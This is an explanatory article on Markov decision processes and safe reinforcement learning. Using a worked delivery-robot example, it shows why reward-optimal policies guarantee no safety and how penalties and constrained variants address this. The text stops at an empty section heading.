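# Markov decision processes and safety: why the basic planning model guarantees none, and how constrained and safe variants add it

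## What is a Markov decision process, and what does solving one deliver?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, a decision maker observes the current situation, picks an action and collects a numerical reward. The next situation is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current situation and the action. Operations researchers use MDPs to manage inventories, queues and maintenance schedules. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, usually models the program's world as an MDP. Solving an MDP means finding a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward on average. The definition includes no separate way to specify what must never happen, and the safe and constrained variants add one in different ways.

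### The five components

Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, build the model from decision epochs, states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.

A decision epoch is a moment when the decision maker chooses an action. For example, a retailer's software might check the stock every midnight and calculate how much to order. Each midnight is an epoch, and the day that follows is a period. The planning horizon is the time over which decisions continue. It is finite if the number of periods is bounded and infinite otherwise.

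The state holds all the information that affects what happens next. Once the state and the action are known, no further fact about the past changes the probabilities of the next state and the rewards. This is the Markov property, which gives the model its name. It is less restrictive than it sounds, because the modeller decides what goes into the state. If a robot's chance of breaking down depends on its battery charge, for example, the state should include the charge. But each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so thirty such facts give more than a billion. The basic model also assumes that the decision maker can see the state. A separate theory of *partially observable* MDPs covers cases where it cannot.

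Each state $s$ has a set of available actions. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. These probabilities add up to one over all $s'$, and they describe the net change over the period, however many random events occur within it. Some states have only one action, "do nothing", and always lead back to themselves. Modellers use these absorbing states to represent the end of a process.

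The reward is a single real number, which may depend on the state, the action and the state that follows. Costs enter as negative rewards. Puterman and Chan illustrate the restriction with a fantasy game in which an action may yield a sword, a shield and a vial of potion. The modeller has to put a number on each item, and the decision maker must then be indifferent between any two collections with the same total. Whatever matters in the problem has to go through this one number. When the criterion is an average, the modeller can also replace the reward for each outcome by its expected value,

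$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s,a,s').$$

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot and can take a short route or a long one. The short route brings a larger reward when the robot succeeds, but the robot fails on it more often. A failed trip gives no reward.

| Route | Reward on delivery | Failure probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 × 10 = 9.00 |
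| Long | 8 | 0.01 | 0.99 × 8 = 7.92 |

A single delivery is a one-period problem, the smallest kind of MDP. The decision maker calculates the expected reward of each action and chooses the action with the highest, which here is the short route, at 9.00 against 7.92. Puterman and Chan treat this calculation as the building block of the subject, since most algorithms for longer problems break them into linked one-period problems.

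Now suppose the robot keeps making deliveries until its first failure. The model needs two states, *ready* and *failed*. The short route leads from *ready* back to *ready* with probability 0.90 and to *failed* with probability 0.10; for the long route, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. *Failed* is an absorbing state with no reward. The choice of route now affects both what the robot earns today and how likely it is to be working tomorrow.

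### Policies, discounting and value

A decision rule specifies how to choose an action at one epoch. It can depend on only the current state or on the whole history of states and actions, and it can name one action or give a probability for each. A policy is a sequence of decision rules, one for every epoch. It is *stationary* if it uses the same rule at every epoch and that rule depends only on the current state, and *deterministic* if it never randomises. "Always take the short route" is both. A robot that tosses a coin at the depot each morning follows a stationary randomised policy. A robot that takes the long route until it has made three deliveries and the short route afterwards follows a history-dependent policy, because the state *ready* doesn't include the number of deliveries.

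A policy and a starting state together fix the probability of every possible course of events, and therefore the average reward. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\, \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s \Big].$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. ($\gamma$ is the usual symbol in machine learning, but Puterman uses $\lambda$.) With $\gamma = 0.95$, a unit of reward one step ahead counts as 0.95 units now.

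Without discounting, the sum of rewards over an infinite horizon can grow without limit, and it may then be impossible to compare policies by their totals. If no single reward exceeds $M$ in size, discounting keeps the size of the sum within $M/(1-\gamma)$. Discounting also has a more concrete interpretation, which Puterman and Chan call surprising. If the process stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, regardless of the decisions made, the expected *undiscounted* reward up to that stop exactly equals the discounted value. For the robot with $\gamma = 0.5$, this is as if the owner tossed a coin after each delivery to decide whether to continue the service.

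Neither reason determines a particular value of $\gamma$. Lecture notes from the University of Alberta on the theory of reinforcement learning acknowledge that the discounted objective "may not faithfully capture the nature of a decision problem", and describe choosing $\gamma$ according to how far ahead one wants to look. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, future rewards become negligible after eight steps when $\gamma = 0.5$ and after 917 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. Alternatives to discounting, such as a finite horizon or the average reward per step, have their own theories, and much of what follows carries over to them with extra conditions.

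### The Bellman equation

Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest value that any policy can reach from state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big\}.$$

The term $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward of the next step. The sum is the average value of the state in which that step ends, on the assumption that the decision maker acts as well as possible from there on, and $\gamma$ shrinks it because it lies one step away. The maximum runs over the actions available in $s$. There is one such equation for each state, and together they determine $V^*$ completely. For the robot, $V^*(\textit{failed}) = 0$, which leaves one equation in one unknown:

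$$V^*(\textit{ready}) = \max\{\, 9 + 0.9\gamma V^*(\textit{ready}),\;\; 7.92 + 0.99\gamma V^*(\textit{ready}) \,\}.$$

A policy is *greedy* with respect to $V^*$ if in every state it takes an action that attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. Szepesvári's *The Fundamental Theorem* states the central result of the theory: in a finite discounted MDP, $V^*$ solves the Bellman equation and every greedy policy achieves $V^*$. A greedy policy can choose its action from the current state alone and break ties by a fixed rule, so **a finite discounted MDP always has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state**.

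Following the greedy rule forever achieves the optimal value $V^*$. To see why, suppose the decision maker follows the rule for one step and then receives a final reward equal to $V^*$ of the state it reaches. By the Bellman equation, the total value is exactly $V^*$ of the starting state. Replacing the final reward with another greedy step, followed by a final reward of $V^*$ at the next state, leaves the total unchanged. After $k$ steps, the final reward has weight $\gamma^k$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows, so the greedy steps alone must account for all of $V^*$.

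Memory cannot help either, though this is less obvious. By the Markov property, two histories that end in the same state lead to the same future actions, probabilities and rewards. If a policy does better after one history than after the other, it could use the better behaviour after both. A policy doesn't need to know the time for a similar reason. As the lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* point out, when there is no end date, the problem from tomorrow onwards looks the same as the problem from today onwards.

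Szepesvári's proof uses the *occupancy measure*, the expected total discounted time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action. For any policy, including one that depends on the past, and any fixed starting state, Szepesvári constructs a memoryless policy that takes each action in each state in the same proportion as the original, weighted by discounted time. Some algebra shows that the two policies have the same occupancy measure. Since value is the sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, they also have the same value.

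In a finite discounted MDP, one policy is optimal from every starting state, so it never has to compromise between them. An MDP with infinitely many actions may have no optimal policy. For example, if action number $a$ gives a reward of $1 - 1/a$, there is always a slightly better action. The theorem covers only the maximisation of one total, without limits on a second quantity such as cost.

### Computing a solution

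Checking every policy is hopeless even for small problems, since 100 states with four actions each allow $4^{100}$ deterministic stationary policies, a number with 61 digits. Value iteration avoids this by treating the Bellman equation as an instruction. Adams, in *Planning via Policy Iteration*, lays it out as follows:

1. Set $V_0(s) = 0$ for every state.
2. For every state and action, compute $Q_k(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{k-1}(s')$, the worth of taking that action now if the old estimate $V_{k-1}$ describes what comes after.
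3. Record the action with the largest $Q_k(s,a)$ in each state, and let that largest number be $V_k(s)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values barely change.

The procedure converges because each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The gap between any two estimates shrinks at the same rate, so every starting guess leads to the same limit.

With a discount factor of 0.5, the robot's calculation at *ready* goes like this:

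| Round | Short: $9 + 0.45\,V_{k-1}$ | Long: $7.92 + 0.495\,V_{k-1}$ | $V_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 7.92 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 13.05 | 12.38 | 13.05 |
| 3 | 14.87 | 14.38 | 14.87 |
| 4 | 15.69 | 15.28 | 15.69 |
| Limit | 16.36 | 16.02 | 16.36 |

The short route has the higher value in every round, so the limit solves $V = 9 + 0.45V$, which gives $9/0.55 \approx 16.36$. The long route has a larger coefficient, 0.495 against 0.45, because the robot is more likely to survive to make another delivery. But discounting halves the value of future deliveries at each step, so the better chance of survival does not make up for the 1.08 that the robot gives up on each long trip.

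The better route depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. The long route is better only if $0.09\,\gamma V$, the extra future value it preserves, exceeds 1.08, which happens once $\gamma$ passes about 0.61. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the long route is worth 72.66 and the short one 47.37. In value iteration, $V_k$ is the best achievable value with exactly $k$ deliveries left. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the short route wins the first two rounds, and the long route wins from the third, by 22.43 to 22.19. A robot with a fixed number of deliveries to make should therefore take the long route until the last two, then switch to the short one. The best rule may need to depend on how many deliveries remain when the horizon is finite, but not when it is infinite.

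Policy iteration starts with any deterministic stationary policy, computes its exact value by solving a system of linear equations, switches to the greedy action in each state, and repeats. Each change strictly improves the policy and there are finitely many such policies, so the process must stop, and it stops at an optimal one. For the robot at $\gamma = 0.5$, suppose the initial policy takes the long route, which has value $7.92/0.505 = 15.68$. Taking the short route once and the long route afterwards is worth 16.06, so the policy switches to the short route. The new policy has value 16.36, and the next iteration leaves it unchanged.

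Linear programming, which maximises a linear quantity under linear conditions, chooses the occupancies directly. Let $x$ and $y$ be the discounted numbers of short and long trips. The robot starts once at *ready* and returns there after each success, which gives the balance $x + y = 1 + 0.45x + 0.495y$. The program maximises $9x + 7.92y$ subject to this balance and to $x, y \ge 0$. The best plan is 1.82 discounted short trips and no long ones, for a total of 16.36 again. This method turns the search for a policy into a search over a set with flat sides, to which one can add further linear conditions.

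### Where the theory comes from

Bellman studied dynamic programming, which solves a long problem as a chain of one-step problems, in a series of papers and a 1957 book. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their handbook of the field, Feinberg and Shwartz list earlier users of the idea, including Abraham Wald in statistics and Kenneth Arrow and colleagues in inventory control. They add that many experts trace MDPs themselves to Lloyd Shapley's work on stochastic games, since a stochastic game with one player is an MDP. The systematic study of MDPs began with Ronald Howard's 1960 book, which introduced policy iteration. According to Feinberg and Shwartz, most research until about the early 1980s dealt with the optimality equations and ways of solving them. Researchers then turned to problems that dynamic programming cannot handle directly, including those with several objectives.

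Martin Puterman brought the first of these bodies of work together in *Markov decision processes* (1994). INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, gave the book an award and described it in the citation as "quickly emerging as the standard reference in the field" (*Past Awards*). About four of its more than six hundred pages cover models with constraints.

Many papers cite Puterman's book as a 2014 work, but it presents the theory as it stood in 1994. The 2014 date comes from an e-book, which a bookseller's entry for *Markov Decision Processes* (2014) dates to 28 August 2014 and labels "Edition Number 1". Wiley had already reissued the text, unabridged, as a paperback (Puterman, 2005).

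The real successor is Puterman and Chan (2026), *Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning*, a 780-page book that adds partially observable models and reinforcement learning. The 2022 draft chapter is part of the same project. The book's publication date has moved, with Puterman's page announcing June 2026 and Cambridge University Press's catalogue *Optimization, OR and risk* listing September 2026 for American buyers and August for British ones.

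### What a solution certifies

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, rebuilt the discounted theory from chapters 5 and 6 of Puterman's book in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their development includes the optimality equations and the existence of an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, and they offer it as a basis for solvers "with formal guarantees". The guarantee in question is an inequality. If $\pi^*$ is the policy that an exact solution delivers, then

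$$V^{\pi^*}(s) \ge V^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi.$$

The comparison covers all policies, including those that randomise or use the full history of states and actions. At a discount factor of 0.5, the robot cannot earn more than 16.36 on average by mixing the routes.

The short route's value of 9.00 is an average, since any single trip earns a reward of either 10 or nothing. Puterman and Chan call a decision maker who goes by expected reward *risk neutral*. Such a person is indifferent between a certain \$100 and an even chance of \$200 or nothing. Puterman and Chan note that most of the literature assumes risk neutrality, and that a different attitude to risk can make a different policy optimal.

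The inequality also holds only for the states, actions, probabilities, rewards and discount factor used in the calculation. If the robot's discount factor is raised to 0.9, the long route is optimal by the same theorem, with a tenth of the failures per trip. The modeller hasn't asked for fewer failures in either case. A failure matters only through the reward the robot loses on that trip and on the later trips it can no longer make, and those later trips count for more when the discount factor is higher.

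## Why does an optimal policy carry no safety guarantee?

An optimal policy can be safe. At a discount factor of 0.9, the delivery robot takes the long route and fails on only one trip in a hundred. But the theorem behind that choice compares total rewards, so it implies nothing about the number of failures.

### What a guarantee has to contain

An explicit safety guarantee is a proved statement that a specific requirement holds under stated assumptions. For example, if every long trip fails with probability 0.01, regardless of what happened before, then a robot that always takes the long route has a probability of at least 0.90 of completing its first ten deliveries without entering the state *failed*. The exact probability is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$. For the short route, the same calculation gives only 0.349.

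Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, give a general form. They call a policy $\pi$ $(1-\delta)$-safe for a set of states $S_{\text{safe}}$ if

$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \text{ for every } t = 0, \dots, T \mid \pi\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The set is the requirement, $1-\delta$ is the level and $T$ is the period. The assumptions affect the condition through $\mathbb{P}$, which depends on the transition probabilities. The condition applies to the whole run, so a 1% chance of failure on each trip does not make the long route 0.99-safe over ten trips.

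The period can also be unlimited. Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, look for the states from which some policy stays within the allowed states forever with probability at least $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 1$ means certainty.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) instead calls for three parts: a specification of which effects are acceptable, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to that model. The paper points out that even evidence from testing rests on assumptions. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that estimate may stop holding if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

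### No state is forbidden

The definition of an MDP does not mark any state as one the agent must avoid. In the robot's model, *failed* is a state with a single action and no reward. Renaming it *retired* would not change the calculation or the optimal policy.

Researchers who want to mark dangerous states therefore add something to the model. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, add a set of *error states*, which are undesirable or dangerous to enter. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) adds a horizon and a function that is positive in unsafe states. Somebody still has to decide which states are unsafe. Under one definition in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), humans label states "safe" or "unsafe", and an agent is safe if it never reaches the unsafe ones.

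### Rare failures disappear into the average

The value of a policy is an average, so gains on ordinary trips can outweigh rare failures. Failures reduce the expected reward per trip by $0.10 \times 10 = 1.00$ on the short route and $0.01 \times 8 = 0.08$ on the long route. The short route loses 0.92 more to failures but earns 2 more on success, so its expected reward is 1.08 higher. This calculation treats a failure as one undelivered parcel. If the robot also hits a cyclist when it fails, the expected reward is the same unless the modeller included the collision in the reward.

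García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about investment, where the portfolio with the highest expected return may still suffer rare, very large losses. One response is to change the criterion, for instance by penalising the variance of the return or maximising its worst outcome. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes such criteria as better than expected reward at preventing rare catastrophes.

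Whether an optimal policy avoids a catastrophe depends on whether the reward reflects it. In a grid world that Geibel and Wysotzki studied, every policy had the same worst outcome, and a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal, because a certain outcome has no variance even if it is a disaster. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore define risk separately from the return, as the probability of entering an error state.

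### The result covers one model and one finished policy

The optimality theorem holds for the transition probabilities the modeller supplied. If the long route really fails on 2% of trips, the chance of ten successful deliveries is 0.817, not 0.904, and the computed solution contains no sign of the error. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that errors in a model's dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions, and that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. The guarantees offered by extensions of the MDP also depend on a model, but an explicit guarantee states that assumption, so somebody can check it.

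The theorem also describes the final policy, whereas a robot that learns by trial has to drive the routes before it knows how often they fail. Under *epsilon-greedy*, a common exploration rule, the robot picks a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the robot already favours the long route, and the owner repairs it after each failure. The robot then takes the short route on 5% of trips and fails on 1.45% of all trips, 45% more often than if it always took the long route.

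García and Fernández warn that epsilon-greedy exploration can make a helicopter crash constantly. They add that an agent with no prior knowledge has to visit a dangerous state before it can label that state as dangerous. In a map-exploration example in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a greedy explorer gets stuck on its third move. Adding a limit on cost does not by itself prevent such failures during learning. According to *SHAPO* (2026), the usual neural-network algorithms for constrained problems start from a random policy and aim for the final policy to satisfy the limit.

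### Safe behaviour as a by-product

Suppose again that the robot keeps delivering until its first failure. With discount factor $\gamma$, always taking the short route is worth $9/(1-0.9\gamma)$ and always taking the long route is worth $7.92/(1-0.99\gamma)$. The two are equal when

$$9\,(1-0.99\gamma) = 7.92\,(1-0.9\gamma), \quad\text{so}\quad 1.08 = 1.782\,\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma = \tfrac{20}{33} \approx 0.606.$$

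The short route is optimal when the discount factor is below 0.606, and the long route is optimal when it is above. An owner who raises the discount factor from 0.60 to 0.61, perhaps because interest rates have fallen, therefore cuts the failure probability per trip from 10% to 1%, even though the model contains no safety requirement.

Other settings have the same kind of effect:

| Setting | Optimal route | Failure probability per trip |
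|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | Short | 10% |
| $\gamma = 0.9$ | Long | 1% |
| $\gamma = 0.9$, reward for a short-route delivery raised from 10 to 16 | Short | 10% |
| $\gamma = 0.9$, free repair before the next trip | Short | 10% |

With the higher reward, the short route is worth 75.79 and the long one 72.66. Free repair also makes the riskier short route optimal. If every trip starts from *ready* whether or not the last one failed, the robot gains nothing from surviving, so the short route is better at every discount factor, earning 9 per trip compared with 7.92 for the long one.

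Switches like the one at 0.606 occur in finite MDPs generally. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, explain that the range of discount factors splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal stationary policy. This happens because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in $\gamma$, and two such curves either coincide or cross only finitely often. They state their theorem for models in which any state can follow any other, but the argument about ratios doesn't need that condition, so it also applies to the robot.

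Raising the discount factor can make the optimal policy riskier. Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 1 at the depot and stop, or cross a busy road, where it fails with probability 0.10, for a reward of 10 that arrives five steps later. Crossing is worth $9\gamma^5$, which exceeds 1 once $\gamma$ passes 0.644, so the optimal policy crosses the road at any discount factor above that. The optimal policy can also switch back and forth as the discount factor rises. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that in an MDP with only two policies, one of them can be optimal on any number of separate intervals of the discount factor.

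### What the model can still calculate

The probabilities in an MDP are enough to work out how often a given policy fails. As Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, set out, fixing a policy removes all the choices and leaves a Markov chain, a random process with known transition probabilities $P^{\pi}(s' \mid s)$. Let $F_n(s)$ be the probability of entering a failure state within $n$ steps from $s$. It equals 1 in a failure state, $F_0$ is 0 everywhere else, and for the remaining states

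$$F_n(s) = \sum_{s'} P^{\pi}(s' \mid s)\, F_{n-1}(s').$$

For a robot that always takes the long route, this becomes $F_n = 0.01 + 0.99\,F_{n-1}$ at *ready*, so $F_n = 1 - 0.99^n$.

| Planned deliveries | Chance of a failure, short route | Chance of a failure, long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63.4% |

So even the long route probably fails within 100 deliveries. An owner who wants the robot to still work after those deliveries should accept neither route, although one of them is optimal at every discount factor.

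The recursion for risk, the probability that a run ends in an error state, looks like a Bellman equation without the maximum because risk is a second value function on the same MDP. Geibel and Wysotzki show this by assigning a cost of 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The total cost of a run is then either 1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability of an error.

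An owner can therefore solve the MDP, compute the optimal policy's failure probability and, if it is low enough, state a guarantee. The guarantee comes from computing that probability, not from solving the MDP. If the probability is too high, the solution doesn't indicate which policy to try next. If there are only two routes, the owner can check the other one, but even a small model can have too many policies to check one by one.

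Minimising the failure probability directly is also an ordinary planning problem. Taking the minimum over actions at each step of the recursion gives the lowest failure probability any policy can reach. For ten deliveries it is 9.6%, so no policy can give this robot at least a 95% chance of ten successes.

For an unlimited period, Omidi and colleagues give a reward of 1 for each step in an allowed state and 0 otherwise, and make every forbidden state absorbing. They prove that the best long-run average reward then equals the highest achievable probability of staying safe forever. For the robot, this probability is zero because it eventually fails on either route. If the owner adds a third action, "stay at the depot", the probability rises to one, but the robot achieves this only by always staying there and making no deliveries.

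Geibel and Wysotzki maximise value among the policies whose risk stays below a threshold chosen by the user, rather than minimising risk itself. Their method uses the same states, actions and transition probabilities as the plain MDP, and adds a set of error states and the threshold. If the states record the failures that matter, the plain MDP is missing something in its objective, not in its description of the world, so the extensions can build on the same MDP.

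### How safe-planning papers describe the gap

Papers on safe planning often state the gap briefly before introducing a remedy, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the objective, because reinforcement learning algorithms generally maximise only expected cumulative reward, which may lead to unsafe behaviour. Junges and colleagues are concerned with learning. In their example, a robot has to cross a room without meeting a janitor who moves at random, and it discovers the cost of each movement only by making it. They write that standard learning would find the lowest-cost strategy "without guaranteeing safety properties". Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write that conventional approaches "do not explicitly consider safety constraints in MDPs", and then add a cost function and a threshold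 to the model.

Other papers leave the point implicit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) cites Puterman for the MDP, gives expected discounted return as its objective, and estimates safety separately. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) calls MDPs the standard model and describes chance-constrained versions, which limit the probability of failure. These statements imply only that a policy's optimality is not evidence that it is safe or unsafe.

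### Is the reward to blame?

A defender of the plain model can reply that an unsafe optimal policy only shows that the reward was badly chosen. If the owner dislikes the short route at $\gamma = 0.5$, the theorem still holds, because that route is optimal for the penalty the owner assigned to a failure.

This reply rests on Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) builds a similar view into its definitions. Its "Safety MDP" has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden function that encodes what the designer really wants. A policy's "safety gap" is the difference between its totals under the two.

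A different reward can change the robot's route, but the reward hypothesis has limits. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) concludes that combining rewards into one is not enough in general when a problem limits the value of some quantities while maximising another. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) finds that a fixed reward on states and actions cannot capture some goals, including those of constrained MDPs.

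It is also unclear whether anyone can write down the right reward. Geibel and Wysotzki imagine a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return measures the plant's yield, and they find it inappropriate for the same number to include the harm from an explosion that may kill people.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a more general version, in which a very capable agent knows its environment and maximises an approximation to the designer's true reward. Under the paper's conditions, the designer would have to supply a prohibitive number of bits of information about the true reward to avoid catastrophe, even though random behaviour would be safe. The result doesn't show that constraints avoid this problem, since the designer has to specify a safety requirement too. For the delivery robot, though,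 a safety requirement is much easier to state than a penalty for collisions. The owner can require a 0.90 probability of completing ten deliveries without a failure, without deciding how many parcels a collision is worth.

Even a correct reward does not guarantee safety. Suppose the robot's reward matches the owner's wishes exactly, so that the safety gap is zero, and the discount factor is 0.5. Under the optimal policy, the robot still fails on a tenth of its trips, and the owner can learn this only by computing the failure probability separately.

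## Can a large enough penalty make the plain model safe?

The most common fix keeps the plain model but subtracts a penalty $P$ from the reward whenever the agent fails. The solver still maximises a single expected total, so all the theorems about optimal policies apply. Whether the optimal policy is also safe depends on the size of $P$, and the size needed depends on the whole problem.

### The right penalty for the robot

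Suppose the robot makes a single delivery. With a penalty $P$ for failure, the short route is worth $9 - 0.10P$ and the long route $7.92 - 0.01P$. The long route is better when $0.09P$ exceeds 1.08, so the robot switches once $P$ exceeds 12.

Now suppose it keeps delivering until its first failure, with a discount factor of 0.5. Always taking the short route is worth $(9-0.10P)/0.55$, and always taking the long route is worth $(7.92-0.01P)/0.505$. The two are equal when

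$$0.505\,(9-0.10P) = 0.55\,(7.92-0.01P), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.189 = 0.045P \quad\text{and}\quad P = 4.2.$$

The threshold is lower because a failure already costs the robot its later deliveries, so the penalty has less left to do. The same calculation for any discount factor gives

$$P = \frac{12 - 19.8\,\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which falls to zero at $\gamma \approx 0.606$, where the robot switches to the long route without any penalty.

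| Setting | Penalty at which the robot switches |
|---|---|
| Single delivery | 12 |
| Single delivery, short-route reward raised from 10 to 16 | 72 |
| Deliveries until failure, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 4.2 |
| Deliveries until failure, $\gamma = 0.9$ | none needed |
| Deliveries until failure, $\gamma = 0.9$, short-route reward raised from 10 to 16 | 7.2 |
| Free repair before the next trip, any $\gamma$ | 12 |

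If the owner sets the penalty to 10 at $\gamma = 0.5$, the long route is optimal. If the owner later adds a free repair service, the same penalty is too small and the short route becomes optimal again, even though a failure is just as harmful to anyone in the robot's way.

The threshold also depends on the failure probabilities. If the long route fails on 2% of trips rather than the assumed 1%, the single-delivery threshold is 14.5. With a penalty of 13, which would be enough at 1%, a robot that learns from experience would still take the short route.

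### When a finite penalty is enough

Engineers often use the penalty as a rule of thumb, but Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that it works under certain conditions. They study deterministic systems, where each state and action lead to only one next state, and require controllers (their word for policies) never to enter a set of failure states.

Avoiding the failure states one step at a time isn't enough, because failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A car one metre from a wall at full speed has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Massiani and colleagues therefore use the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which at least one controller avoids failure forever. It is the largest region in which an agent can stay safe, and an agent that leaves it will fail within a finite time, whatever it does.

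The theorem relates two problems. In the constrained problem, the designer maximises discounted reward using only controllers that never fail from any state in the kernel. In the penalised problem, the designer can use any controller but subtracts $p$ from the reward on failure. The theorem assumes that an agent outside the kernel always fails within some fixed number of steps $T_f$. Under this assumption, there is a finite threshold $p^*$ such that, whenever $p > p^*$, every optimal controller of the penalised problem is safe and also optimal for the constrained problem.

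The proof compares the values of states inside and outside the kernel. Outside the kernel, the agent can collect only a bounded amount of reward before it fails and incurs the penalty $p$, weighted by at least $\gamma^{T_f}$. Raising $p$ can therefore make the value of every state outside the kernel as low as needed. Inside the kernel, the value is at least the best safe controller's return, which doesn't depend on $p$ because that controller never incurs the penalty. Once $p$ is large enough, leaving the kernel is worse than any way of staying in it.

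Raising $p$ above the threshold doesn't change the values inside the kernel, because an optimal controller that starts there never incurs the penalty. A designer who doesn't know the threshold can therefore set $p$ higher than necessary without harm. The robot's owner doesn't have this freedom when every delivery carries some risk, because any increase in the penalty changes the value of every route.

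### How large the penalty has to be

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses the same kind of comparison, with a charge $C$ at every step once the agent is in an unsafe state. Suppose rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within $H$ steps. The unsafe action is then worth at most $\big(r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H\big)/(1-\gamma)$, while staying safe forever is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Safe actions are therefore better whenever

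$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and ten steps to failure, the charge per step has to exceed 0.11 at $\gamma = 0.99$, 1.87 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1,023 at $\gamma = 0.5$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a loss ten steps away is weighted by less than a thousandth, so the charge has to be very large to affect the current decision.

Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential growth in an example with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses one unit of reward per unit of time on the shelf, unless it reaches the far end, and gains one per unit of time while falling, until it hits the ground and breaks. With the settings in their plots, the formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 295 if it lasts five. They advise designers to make the robot "fail fast" by putting the penalty on the first doomed state when one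 leads to another. A longer planning horizon also lowers the threshold, because the penalty counts more in the decision that caused the failure, but only up to a point. If staying safe brings small losses, a longer horizon includes more of them and the threshold rises again.

The reward for the task matters just as much. Massiani and colleagues simulated a thruster-equipped satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They computed its values on a grid with a discount factor of 0.6. In one version, where the satellite earned a reward of 1 only when it was at rest at the target distance, any positive penalty for failure was enough.

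In another version, the satellite earned a reward of 1 whenever it was near the target distance, at any speed, and making the value function safe everywhere took a penalty of 111. A satellite moving too fast to avoid failure still collects reward as it passes the target, so some states where failure is unavoidable have higher values than some safe states until the penalty outweighs that reward. A third version, which subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, needed a penalty of 136. Designers often add such terms to the reward to make learning easier, and each one can change the penalty they need.

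A formula gives a sufficient penalty, but it requires the longest time to failure and the lowest value anywhere in the viability kernel. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that these are often hard to obtain and that designers rarely know the kernel accurately. Choosing a huge penalty instead can lead to poor exploration or a numerically ill-conditioned problem, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

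The proof relies on the penalty lowering values outside the kernel without affecting values inside it, but a neural network uses the same parameters for both. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough with a neural network.

### When every route carries some risk

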